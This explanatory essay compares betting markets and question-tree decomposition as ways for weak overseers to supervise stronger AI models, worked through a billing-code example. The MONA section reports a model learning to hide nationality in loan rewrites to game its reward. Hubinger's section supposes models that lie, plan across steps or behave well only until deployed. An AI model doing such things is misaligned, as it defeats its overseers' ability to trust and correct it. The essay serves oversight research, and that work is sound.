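# Betting markets of many weak overseers and recursive task decomposition as ways to supervise stronger AI models

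## The oversight problem, betting markets and question trees

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI models whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving effective human feedback to models that may surpass humans. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, a model's answers are scored by people or by a second model that imitates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorer cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards both. Anyone who later has to decide whether to use the model's work faces the same difficulty.

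One response is to combine many weak overseers, meaning human or AI evaluators who cannot check all of a stronger model's output alone. A betting market lets them stake money on whether the output is sound, so that the price pools their opinions. A decomposition tree splits the question "is this sound?" into smaller questions until someone can answer each one, then combines the answers. Neither is established practice in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

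### Where a single evaluator falls short

A model can be too hard for its evaluator to supervise without being more capable in every respect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, gives two conditions under which human supervision stops scaling: the agent works faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. A third condition is that the agent's reasoning is too hard to follow, even for a reviewer with enough time and the right training.

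Length is the best documented of these, because software companies already face it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers did not reverse earlier changes more often, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though that measure misses many defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a much larger company. Of those who answered the question, 47% said that at least half the time they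 encountered changes too large to review. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who used AI to help them review had no less trouble keeping up, although they may have turned to it because they had the most to review.

Specialism and difficulty matter more in the cases from mathematics. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that a program could check the formal version line by line, and that there were another 1,147 pages. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe the hard question as whether the theorem proved was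 the one announced. The theorem was slightly too weak at first. The committee had to write stronger tests, which very few people could have written, and the proof then passed them. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher's blog post about another AI proof, complains of a different obstacle, a write-up that dwells on routine set-up and then hurries past the crucial step.

An evaluator in this position tends to defer to the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people help from GPT-4 on questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Neither of the two simple aids the researchers tried helped overall, though reading arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers,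 including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever answer the model chooses to defend. Since current models mostly choose the correct one, this judge would score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight. An evaluator needs to notice when the model is wrong, and high average accuracy is little evidence that it does.

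### A change of 64 modules

Suppose a company asks a strong model to rework its billing software. The model returns a change that touches 64 modules, each a self-contained piece of code, and each reviewer has time to read only two. The company also has a judge, a trusted team of senior engineers whose verdict settles disputes. The judge can audit a change by checking all of it, but this is slow and costly, so it can audit only a small sample of changes.

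Thirty-two reviewers, reading two modules each, can cover all 64 modules once. That is enough to find a fault inside one module, if the reviewer recognises it. But faults can also lie in how two modules fit together, and the reviewers see only 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs side by side. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about such a fault, in an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the code had been merged.

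### The same change on a betting market

The company could open a market on the claim "an audit would find no serious fault in this change". A "yes" contract pays 1 if the judge upholds the claim and nothing if the judge rejects it; a "no" contract does the reverse. Someone who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be upheld expects to profit by buying "yes" at any price below 0.80, which is why people read the price as a probability. The event or verdict that decides which contracts pay is called the resolution. Public markets usually resolve on an event such as an election, and *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) assumes an outcome that people can verify afterwards with little controversy. Here the market resolves on the judge's verdict, so the company must also decide what happens to bets on changes that nobody audits.

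The company also has to pay reviewers in a way that rewards honest reports. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and the outcome, and it is proper if an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected pay. Many natural formulas are not proper. Suppose a reviewer who reports probability r earns r when the claim holds and 1 − r when it fails. If the reviewer's true belief is 0.8, the expected pay is 0.2 + 0.6r, which is greatest when the reviewer reports r = 1. Paying the logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to the actual outcome makes the honest report the best choice, because the expected pay is then 0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln(1 − r), which is greatest at r = 0.8.

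A scoring rule works for one person, but it leaves the company with 32 separate forecasts. An ordinary market produces a single price, but it needs people on both sides of a trade. Hanson describes a case in which a single trader has useful information and all the others are aware that they have none. Nobody will take the other side of the bet, so the information never reaches the price. Reviewers who have each read different modules are in this position.

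Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and absorbs a bounded loss. Each trader replaces the current probability with a new one and receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) develops in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. It runs on a cost function:

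C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold, and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount that the purchase adds to C. The price of "yes" is e^(y/b) divided by (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

With b = 100, y and n are both zero before any trade, so C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3 and the price is 0.5. Ruth, a reviewer, reads the two modules she thought most likely to go wrong, finds them sound, and rightly believes that the claim has a probability of 0.8. To bring the price to 0.8 she needs e^(y/100) = 4, so she buys 138.6 contracts. C rises to 160.9, so she pays 91.6. She gains 47.0 if the judge upholds the claim and loses 91.6 otherwise, an expected profit of 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. Her expected profit would have been 16.7 if she had stopped at 0.7, and 14.8 if she had continued to 0.9.

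Ruth's expected profit of 19.3 is b times the relative entropy between her belief and the opening price. Relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and here it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers, derives the same expression for the operator's average loss when the closing price is right. The sponsor is buying information, and pays more for a trade that corrects a larger error.

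Now Omar reads two other modules and finds that some customers will pay twice. He buys "no" until the price falls from 0.8 to 0.1, which allows for a small chance that the judge will not count this as serious.

| | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if the judge upholds the claim | Profit if the judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 0.5 to 0.8 | 138.6 "yes" | 91.6 | 47.0 | −91.6 |
| Omar, 0.8 to 0.1 | 358.4 "no" | 207.9 | −207.9 | 150.4 |
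| Sponsor | | | 160.9 | −58.8 |

If Omar is right, Ruth's lost stake covers most of his winnings and the sponsor adds 58.8. The sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade, and never exceeds b ln 2 = 69.3. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general limit as b times the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

A simple poll would have hidden Omar's discovery, because if 31 reviewers say 0.8 and he says 0.1, the average is 0.78. On the market, he can move the price as far as he is willing to pay for, but it stays there only if the others take his trade as evidence. A reviewer who has seen two clean modules and ignores what Omar might know will buy "yes" again and push the price back up. Hanson notes that, in theory, rational people who start from the same assumptions and keep hearing one another's estimates must end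 up agreeing. Actual conversation falls well short of this, and speculative markets seem to come closer, though not all the way.

The constant b also sets the liquidity, which is how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 10, Ruth's trade would cost 9.2 and earn her an expected 1.9, perhaps too little to bother with. With a larger b, informed traders earn more, but the price is more expensive to move, including for someone who only wants to mislead the company.

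Even a generous subsidy gives reviewers little reason to read modules nobody has checked. Suppose everyone, including the market, starts at a 0.8 probability that the code has no serious fault, with b = 100. If there is a fault, it is equally likely to be in any of the 64 modules, and anyone who reads that module will see it. A reviewer who opens two unread modules has a 1 in 160 chance of finding a fault and would earn about 161 for it, so the expected reward is about 1. Yet the sponsor should expect to pay about 50 in all if the traders eventually establish the truth. An expected reward of 1 may be enough for a reviewer who already knows the code to glance at two modules, but not for one who needs an afternoon to understand them.

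### The same change as a tree

With a question tree, the company assigns reviewers to read the code instead of waiting for someone to find reading it profitable. The question at the top, the root, is again whether an audit would find a serious fault. Each of the 32 questions at the bottom, the leaves, covers two modules, and one reviewer can answer it by reading them. The reviewer writes a short report on any faults, what the modules need from the rest of the program, and what they supply to it.

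Sixteen reviewers then do the first combination steps. Each takes two leaf reports, checks whether they fit together, and writes one report covering four modules. Eight more reviewers combine those reports in pairs, then four, then two, and a last reviewer answers the root question from two reports that cover 32 modules each. The whole tree takes 63 small tasks, 31 of them combination steps, and nobody reads more than two modules or two reports. If enough reviewers work at the same time, it takes six rounds.

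Suppose module 7 sends a time limit in seconds and module 50 reads it as milliseconds. Each module looks fine on its own. In a tree that groups the modules in numerical order, only the reviewer at the root can compare the two units, and each unit must first be passed up through five successive reports. If each report includes the relevant unit 95% of the time, independently of the others, both reach the root with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The reviewer then still has to notice that they conflict.

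A better split would include an early question about which modules exchange times and in what units, and a reviewer would spot the mismatch at once in the short list of answers. But somebody would only think to ask this if they suspected that units might be a problem. Much of the skill in building a question tree is therefore in choosing the sub-questions, and proposals such as iterated amplification are meant to hand that choice over to AI models step by step.

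### Pooling judgements and organising reasoning

A market pools judgements that people already hold or can easily form, while a tree organises reasoning that nobody has yet done. Hanson's stated aim is to capture what people know together with "everything they could learn with a modest effort". If no reviewer has read both module 7 and module 50, the mismatch between them falls outside that limit, and thirty-two well-paid, honest traders could settle on a price of 0.8 without knowing that the fault exists.

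The market has the advantage over the tree when finding a mistake takes specialist knowledge and the company does not know whom to ask. An engineer who has spent years on tax rounding can recognise a mistake in one module and bet on it without anyone having to seek that engineer out. A tree uses such knowledge only if the right question reaches the right person. *Prediction Markets*, an essay on betting in practice, gives the example of an employee who knows that the prototypes are going badly. That employee would be unlikely to bet against the company's shares for that reason, but could bet directly on next year's sales.

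The tree suits long work better than the market does, since it guarantees that somebody reads every module. Both methods are doubtful when the reasoning is too hard to follow. A tree helps if the argument breaks into steps that a weak overseer can check, and a market helps if at least a few traders understand the argument or have good reason to distrust it.

Theory can show what a betting market or question tree would achieve with ideal participants. Controlled experiments can show what real participants do when the experimenter knows the answer. For example, *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared markets with individual scoring rules. Observed markets can show how accurate prices are when traders risk their own money, but only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and they seldom have a comparison group to show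 why the prices were right or wrong.

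## Market designs that bet on a judge's verdict

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets* that a market which waits for a public event cannot handle questions that depend on judgement or interpretation. Whether a stronger model's answer is good is usually such a question. If billing software charges people twice, complaints will arrive eventually, but the company wants to know before release. A flaw in a long proof may never lead to a public event. The bet therefore has to pay out on something else, usually a judge's opinion.

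*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) proposed betting markets on scientific controversies, settled by a judge's verdict. An author would word the possible answers to a question, and a judging organisation would promise to give a verdict later. The verdict could be a matter of degree, so if the judges came down 98% in favour of a claim, a contract on it would pay 0.98. The judges' fee would come out of the stakes, which would give traders a reason to sell before the verdict. Hanson argued for trusting the verdict because most people expect to agree with a knowledgeable, detached and diverse group that has studied a question for long enough. That is harder to believe when the AI model being supervised knows much more about the question than the judges do.

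### Auditing a random few

Suppose the company opens a market on each of the model's changes. When trading closes, it picks 2% of the changes at random, the judge audits them, and their contracts pay out according to the verdict. For the other 98%, the company uses the closing price as the score. It might merge any change priced above 0.95, or use the price as the reward when it trains the model. Reviewers don't know which changes the judge will check, so they have to take all of them seriously. The parts of this design are old, but using it on AI output would be new. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of such output.

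The simplest way to treat bets on unaudited changes is to cancel them and return the money, but this nearly eliminates the expected reward for being right. Ruth, the reviewer who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8, expected a profit of 19.3 when an audit was certain. At a 2% audit rate, she expects 0.02 × 19.3, or about 0.39, which is too little to justify reading two modules of code.

The company can restore Ruth's incentive by making all stakes fifty times larger, which it does by raising the market maker's constant b from 100 to 5,000. The sponsor's average cost per change is the same as with small stakes and certain audits, because only one market in fifty pays out. But the most the sponsor can lose on a single audited change rises from 69.3 to about 3,466. Ruth must deposit 4,581 for a trade that used to cost her 91.6. If she bets on a hundred changes at once, she needs 458,000, although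 the judge will probably audit only two of them.

Hanson's "audit lottery" avoids the large deposits by gambling with the stakes themselves. His example is a market that holds $10, with a judge who charges $5 and a rule that fees may take at most 10% of the stakes. The market needs $50 before judging can go ahead, so it bets its $10 at roughly one chance in five of winning $50. If it wins, every contract grows fivefold in value and the judge gets to work. If it loses, every contract becomes worthless and no judge is needed. At a 2% audit rate, Ruth's choices look like this:

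| | Deposit | No audit (98%) | Judge upholds the claim (1.6%) | Judge rejects the claim (0.4%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes, refunded if no audit | 91.6 | 0 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 0.39 |
| Stakes fifty times larger, refunded if no audit | 4,581 | 0 | 2,350 | −4,581 | 19.3 |
| Audit lottery | 91.6 | −91.6 | 6,840 | −91.6 | 19.3 |

A reviewer who cares only about the average payoff would find the lottery as good as the larger stakes, but few reviewers would enjoy losing their money 98% of the time because of a draw unrelated to their work. Hanson suggests that traders could insure themselves by betting on the other side of the lottery. The company could also pay bonuses and never collect losses, but a reviewer who cannot lose has a reason to exaggerate. This would be easier with AI overseers, since their deposits can be notional. But a training signal that arrives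 in one case out of fifty, and is then fifty times as large, is noisy.

If the judge audited only the changes that look worst, such as those priced below 0.5, nobody would ever test the high prices, and a trader could protect a bad change from scrutiny by keeping its price up. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a compromise in which a cheap auditor screens every answer and an expensive judge also reviews a random share of the answers the auditor did not flag. An auditor who doesn't report a fault then risks a penalty if the random review exposes it. The company could do the same by auditing 20% of the low-priced changes and 2% of the rest, with stakes five times larger for the low-priced changes and fifty times larger for the rest. Ruth's expected profit from an honest trade would then be the same wherever the price ended up.

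### Settling bets without an audit

Larger stakes would be unnecessary if unaudited bets could pay out on something easier to obtain than a verdict, such as the closing price. If Ruth bought "yes" at 0.6 and trading ended at 0.8, she would make money. But each trader would then be betting on what the others will do. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check, calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value".

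*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market for questions whose answers can't be checked. Traders report one at a time, and after each report the market ends with a fixed probability. The last report is used in place of the truth, because the last trader has seen everyone else's. The final few traders receive a flat fee, and earlier ones earn more the closer they came to the last report. The paper proves that no trader gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their information is independent given the truth. A stronger model's work could easily break the second assumption. If its write-up contains a persuasive mistake, all the reviewers will tend to err in the same direction, and the last one will be no closer to the truth than the first.

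The few experiments are largely inconclusive. In one that the 2024 review describes, people guessed the share of black balls in an urn, and markets that paid on the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants had failed the comprehension check and may not have realised the market was unusual. In another experiment, with 78 participants, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

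Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, offer a stronger reason to cancel the unaudited bets. They consider students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants check a few. A student can read an essay properly or glance at its length and grammar. If every student glances, their grades will all agree, and any scheme that pays for agreement will reward them. For essays that no assistant has checked, they compare paying students according to how their grades match other students' grades with paying a fixed amount. Paying a fixed amount makes careful grading worthwhile with fewer trusted checks. The result does not transfer directly to a market, because these students are not trading and cannot see each other's grades. But traders face the same temptation, since judging a write-up by its polish is even easier than judging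 an essay by its grammar.

Hossain and colleagues propose resolving the market on evidence that traders submit. In their main example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at some task and submit test questions with answers. Once a fixed number of questions has come in, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. An AI model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions. Each question is a small part of the total, so a trader gains little by holding some back. The design suits comparing average performance better than finding a single serious fault. If traders bet on whether some code works, and 99 submitted tests pass while one shows a customer being charged twice, the market will most likely resolve in favour of the code.

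### AI safety via market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, also bets on a person's opinion, but replaces the crowd of traders with two AI models. A model called M predicts what a human, H, will think about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, Adv, supplies arguments that would change the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. M states the probability that H will finally answer "yes".
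2. Adv, which can see M's prediction and consult M, writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. M reads the argument and predicts again, and the two steps repeat until M's predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds is over.
4. H reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, h.

M's loss at each step measures how badly its prediction p matches h. One suitable loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p). Adv's loss is lower the further its latest argument moved M's prediction, in either direction. After training, the developers keep M and discard Adv.

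Suppose the question is whether the billing change is free of serious faults, and that H ends up at 0.05.

| Adv's latest argument | M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 1.54 | |
| Module 50 misreads a time limit and charges the customer again | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Another module blocks duplicate charges | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| The block covers card payments only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

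M's largest loss comes from its opening prediction, so training pushes that prediction towards 0.05. If training works, M will eventually output H's considered answer straight away, because it will have learned to anticipate the arguments.

Hubinger explains the name with the example of a trader who can change the thing being traded. Suppose "yes" costs 0.80 and the trader can do something that lowers the true probability to 0.10. If the trader first spends 100 on "no" contracts at 0.20 each and then acts, the 500 contracts are worth 0.90 each on average, for an expected profit of 350. The price is therefore stable only when no available action would move the probability much. If the actions are arguments and the probability is H's opinion, a stable price is one that no further argument would shift.

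This procedure relies on a market equilibrium, with M acting as the market maker, but Adv is the only trader and H can be a single person. It doesn't gather knowledge from many weak overseers, so the tax specialist who recognises a rounding error has no way to contribute. H learns of the error only if Adv finds it and can explain it. Hubinger also acknowledges that H may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case M will accurately predict a mistaken opinion.

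Both models must be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its loss at the current step. An Adv that planned ahead could reveal its information in small pieces to earn more reward, or make a false argument now to be rewarded for refuting it later. Because Adv's arguments may draw on M's answers, an M that planned ahead could steer the discussion to make H easier to predict. It could also behave well in training only to get deployed. Hubinger therefore proposes adding the result of an oversight check, which M helps carry out, to each model's loss. He expects that checking whether a model plans across steps at all will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

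A myopic Adv might still lie if the lie immediately changed M's prediction. Hubinger proposes storing each argument with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote that argument. At the next step, Adv can question the copy or inspect its internal workings. If Adv exposes a lie, M's prediction swings back and Adv earns a large reward. Once M has learned that lies of this kind get exposed, it will stop reacting to them and Adv will have no reason to tell them, though lies that nobody can expose would still work.

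The method extends to open-ended questions if M predicts the full text of H's answer. In principle, it covers every argument that might persuade H, while a debate between two models covers the best case for only two positions. An early commenter thought the method would settle fewer questions than debate, comparing it to the complexity class NP and debate to PSPACE. The post reports no experiments, but *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since tried the idea on language models.

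### When the price decides what gets released

A company might prefer to bet on the outcome it cares about, such as whether a change will cause a billing incident within 90 days of its release. But the company also wants to use the price to decide whether to release the change. If the price leads it to block the release, it can't observe the outcome and has to cancel the bets.

Suppose a market with b = 100 prices the claim "if released, this change will cause no serious incident" at 0.8, and the company releases anything priced at 0.7 or higher. Omar has found the double payment and thinks the claim has only a 10% chance of being true. If he moves the price to 0.1, the company blocks the change and returns his money, so he earns nothing. If he moves it only to 0.7, the company releases the change, and his expected profit is 0.9 × 40.5 − 0.1 × 13.4, or about 35. He therefore earns more by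 hiding most of what he knows, and the company releases a change that makes customers pay twice.

One known remedy is to make random exceptions. The company could release 1% of the blocked changes and multiply the stakes on those by a hundred, using the same arithmetic as for audits. Omar's expected profit from an honest trade would then be about 115, and he would have no reason to stop at 0.7. But the company would be releasing some changes that are likely to fail according to its own market's prices. It could limit the damage to a billing page by trying the changes on a few test accounts, but even one exception in a hundred may be too many for an action that nobody can undo.

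Srinivasan and colleagues mention this need for random choices and add that bets on decisions may not reveal cause and effect. In their example, a market predicts higher mortality with a health programme than without it, even though the programme works, because governments adopt it only when mortality is already high. Similarly, if the company rushes out changes mainly when its billing system is already failing, traders will correctly expect more incidents after a release, but the company will learn little from their bets about whether this release would cause one.

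The other remedy is to have traders bet on the judge's verdict. The judge can audit a blocked change as easily as a released one, so Omar gets paid for his discovery even when it stops the release. But the company gives up any information that only real use would provide. If a fault is too subtle for the judge to recognise, traders who foresee it have no reason to reveal it.

### A prediction market as the source of approval

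Ignoring real consequences can be an advantage when training a model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want if they understood it. Reward hacking is especially hard to catch when one action sets up a later one and neither looks wrong by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward and on the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

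In one test of MONA, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe similar finances more negatively for some nationalities, and its decisions became nearly perfect. Under MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality. The researchers then based MONA's approval reward on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model again encoded nationality in its rewrites, even though the training was still myopic.

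The authors have given different answers on whether a market could supply the approval. *MONA*, a January 2025 blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, includes a prediction market among the acceptable sources, provided that approval does not depend on the action's actual outcome. The paper itself rates a market as less safe than the overseer's own prediction, because traders may notice the hidden code, expect it to earn a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it. The authors later ruled out highly accurate predictions of outcomes, such as those from prediction markets, because they would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. The stricter view seems right, because training on a price that predicts the outcome well enough encourages the same plans as training on the outcome.

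A reader of the blog post raised a separate objection, that a price comes without an explanation, so traders might correctly guess that a plan will work without anyone understanding how. The authors agreed that, with a market, they could no longer say that individual humans understood the strategy.

Both objections concern markets that predict outcomes. A market could instead resolve on whether a judge, shown only the original application and the rewrite, finds the rewrite fair and free of any trace of nationality. Suppose the traders are well informed and the judge always approves an honest rewrite. A market on whether the loan decision will be correct would price the honest rewrite at 0.70 and the coded one at about 1, so training would favour the coded one. A market on the verdict would price the honest rewrite at 1. If the judge would spot the code 30% of the time, this market would price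 the coded rewrite at 0.70, and training would discourage it. If the judge would never spot the code, the market would price both rewrites at 1, and training would favour neither. The objection about outcomes therefore does not apply to a market on the verdict.

The model can still gain by making a single step look better to the judge than it is, and MONA does not prevent this under any form of approval. The model also gains nothing from a good idea that the judge cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limitation. They doubt that MONA would have taught the Go program AlphaGo its Move 37, which baffled top players at the time.

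The complaint that prices come without explanations is still partly right. If the judge approves only reasoning they can follow, a high price means the judge probably could follow it, but nobody has tried to follow 98% of the model's work. Paying traders for evidence as well as for bets, as Hossain and colleagues propose, would at least leave some evidence to read.

The protection also depends on what the judge knows when giving the verdict. If the judge reviews the rewritten applications after seeing which loans went well, good results may influence the verdict, and traders will again profit from predicting results. The company's judge can run finished code to see whether it works, but when approving one step of a longer task, the judge must not see what the model did next. This complicates one of Hanson's safeguards, an appeals market in which traders bet on whether a later, better-paid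 group would uphold the verdict. That group would have to work from the original material alone.

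## Tree designs that split a question into parts

Traders who bet on a judge's verdict have no reason to reveal a fault that the judge would miss. Tree designs are meant to improve the verdict itself by letting the judge hand parts of the question to helpers.

### Humans consulting HCH

The idealised form of such a tree is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, and nobody could build it literally. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a person called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies without end.

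In a finite version, Hugh answers alone at level 0. At level 1 he can ask level-0 copies of himself sub-questions, at level 2 he can ask level-1 copies, and so on. The company's tree of 63 small tasks is a level-5 version in which everyone above the bottom level asks two sub-questions, except that the company fixed the questions in advance, while each copy of Hugh writes his own. If each copy asked ten sub-questions, a level-9 tree would need more than a billion copies.

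In the simplest version, each copy sees one question and returns one answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, describes a richer version called strong HCH. A copy that asks a sub-question also gets a pointer to the copy that answered it, and can use the pointer to ask a follow-up or pass the pointer to another copy. The reviewer at the root of the billing tree could then go back to the copy that read module 50 and ask which units the module uses.

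The main reason to trust such a tree is that it consists entirely of people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives this reason but accepts that the people might still carry out a bad policy together, by accident or on purpose. HCH may also be too weak, because adding more people to the tree won't solve a problem that requires an insight no series of small steps can reproduce.

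### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a way to approximate this tree with a model, X, and a human overseer, H. Each step of the training loop needs something different to be true:

1. H receives a question from a training set. The set must cover the questions the company cares about and also the sub-questions that come up along the way, or X will not learn to answer them.
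2. H writes a sub-question, X answers it, and H decides what to ask next, up to a fixed number of sub-questions. H must be able to find a useful split, though H need not see everything. With a hundred-page design document, H could look at small parts as needed.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question. H has to rely on X's answers here, and the result must be better than X's answer would have been alone. A small improvement is enough.
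4. X trains to give H's final answer straight away, without the sub-questions. X must learn to do this on new questions too.
5. The loop repeats with the improved X. X's mistakes must not build up faster than its skill.

In practice, training takes more examples than people could write, so a second model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of them.

At first X's answers are useless, and it learns only from questions that H can answer alone, such as whether two modules of the billing code are sound. Once X can answer those, H can handle four modules by asking X about each pair. X then learns to answer for four, which lets H handle eight. If everything works, X can answer for all 64 modules after six rounds.

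X then answers directly, without a tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that X will usually have learned a different procedure from the one in the tree, perhaps one that treats the problem as a whole. Answering directly is faster, but a reviewer who doubts an answer has no sub-answers to inspect and would have to rebuild the tree.

Hubinger notes that X would match HCH exactly only with unlimited data, model size and training time. In the 2018 tests, which used puzzles and a hand-written program instead of H, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level.

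Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the scheme as a whole. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he writes that he can't see any concrete set-up in which all the parts work at once, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty seems to make others worse. The billing tree has this kind of trade-off. If each reviewer reads eight modules instead of two, fewer faults involve modules split between reviewers, but each reviewer's job becomes harder to do well and harder for a model to imitate.

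### Recursive reward modelling

In iterated amplification, the helpers contribute to the answer and the model learns to copy the result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the model produce its work by any method and uses helpers only to evaluate it. People score the work with the helpers' assistance, and a reward model learns to predict their scores, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

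The company would first train a helper on a job that reviewers can score unaided, such as listing what each module sends to the others and should receive back. Reviewers would then use these lists to score whole changes to the billing system, and their scores would train a second, more capable model. That model could help them score changes across several systems, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar.

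The main model does not imitate anyone, so it can find solutions that no person would have thought of. But Hubinger finds it harder to say what the resulting tree would do than what HCH would do, because every level contains a model that has learned to pursue a reward.

The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model says only that the billing change has no serious fault, checking the answer is as hard as working it out. They would also ask for an explanation, since a written argument that no customer can pay twice at least gives reviewers something to check.

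The evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If helpers check that the new code is correct and fast, but nobody checks whether it records each payment, the model may drop the records to make the code faster. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for what the proposal leaves out.

They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study in theory a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next trusted overseer. They find conditions under which the chain succeeds and calculate how many links make success most likely.

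Some evidence suggests that extra levels of evaluation help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 people either answer questions, judge two earlier answers, or judge two such judgements. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. Part of the rise came from the extra work behind each judgement, since a majority vote among direct answers reached 82% with the same total effort that produced the 91%. A third level of critique raised accuracy again, to 94% in mathematics and from 61% to 67% in English reading. When AI models wrote the mathematics answers and critiques, accuracy still rose over the first two levels, but people did slightly worse at the third than at the second. The gap was only one to three questions out of 64, so the third level may have made no difference.

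### A fault between two branches

Suppose module 12 requests a customer's payment and retries if it gets no response within 30 seconds. Module 41, which communicates with the bank, sometimes takes 40 seconds to respond. Each module works as documented, but together they charge some customers twice.

Ruth now has the root question and splits it herself. She asks whether the code charges the right amount, whether the invoices are correct, whether refunds work, and whether the system recovers when a connection fails. On the first question, a helper reports that module 41 charges exactly the amount it is given. On the last, another helper reports that module 12 retries after 30 seconds, which is normal practice. All the helpers' reports are true, so Ruth concludes that an audit would find no serious fault.

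More careful reports could have prevented the failure in the tree where a report left out a unit of time. In this tree the reports are fine, but nobody asked a necessary question. If anyone asks what happens when the bank's reply arrives after the retry, two helpers can look up the two times, 30 and 40 seconds, and the fault is obvious.

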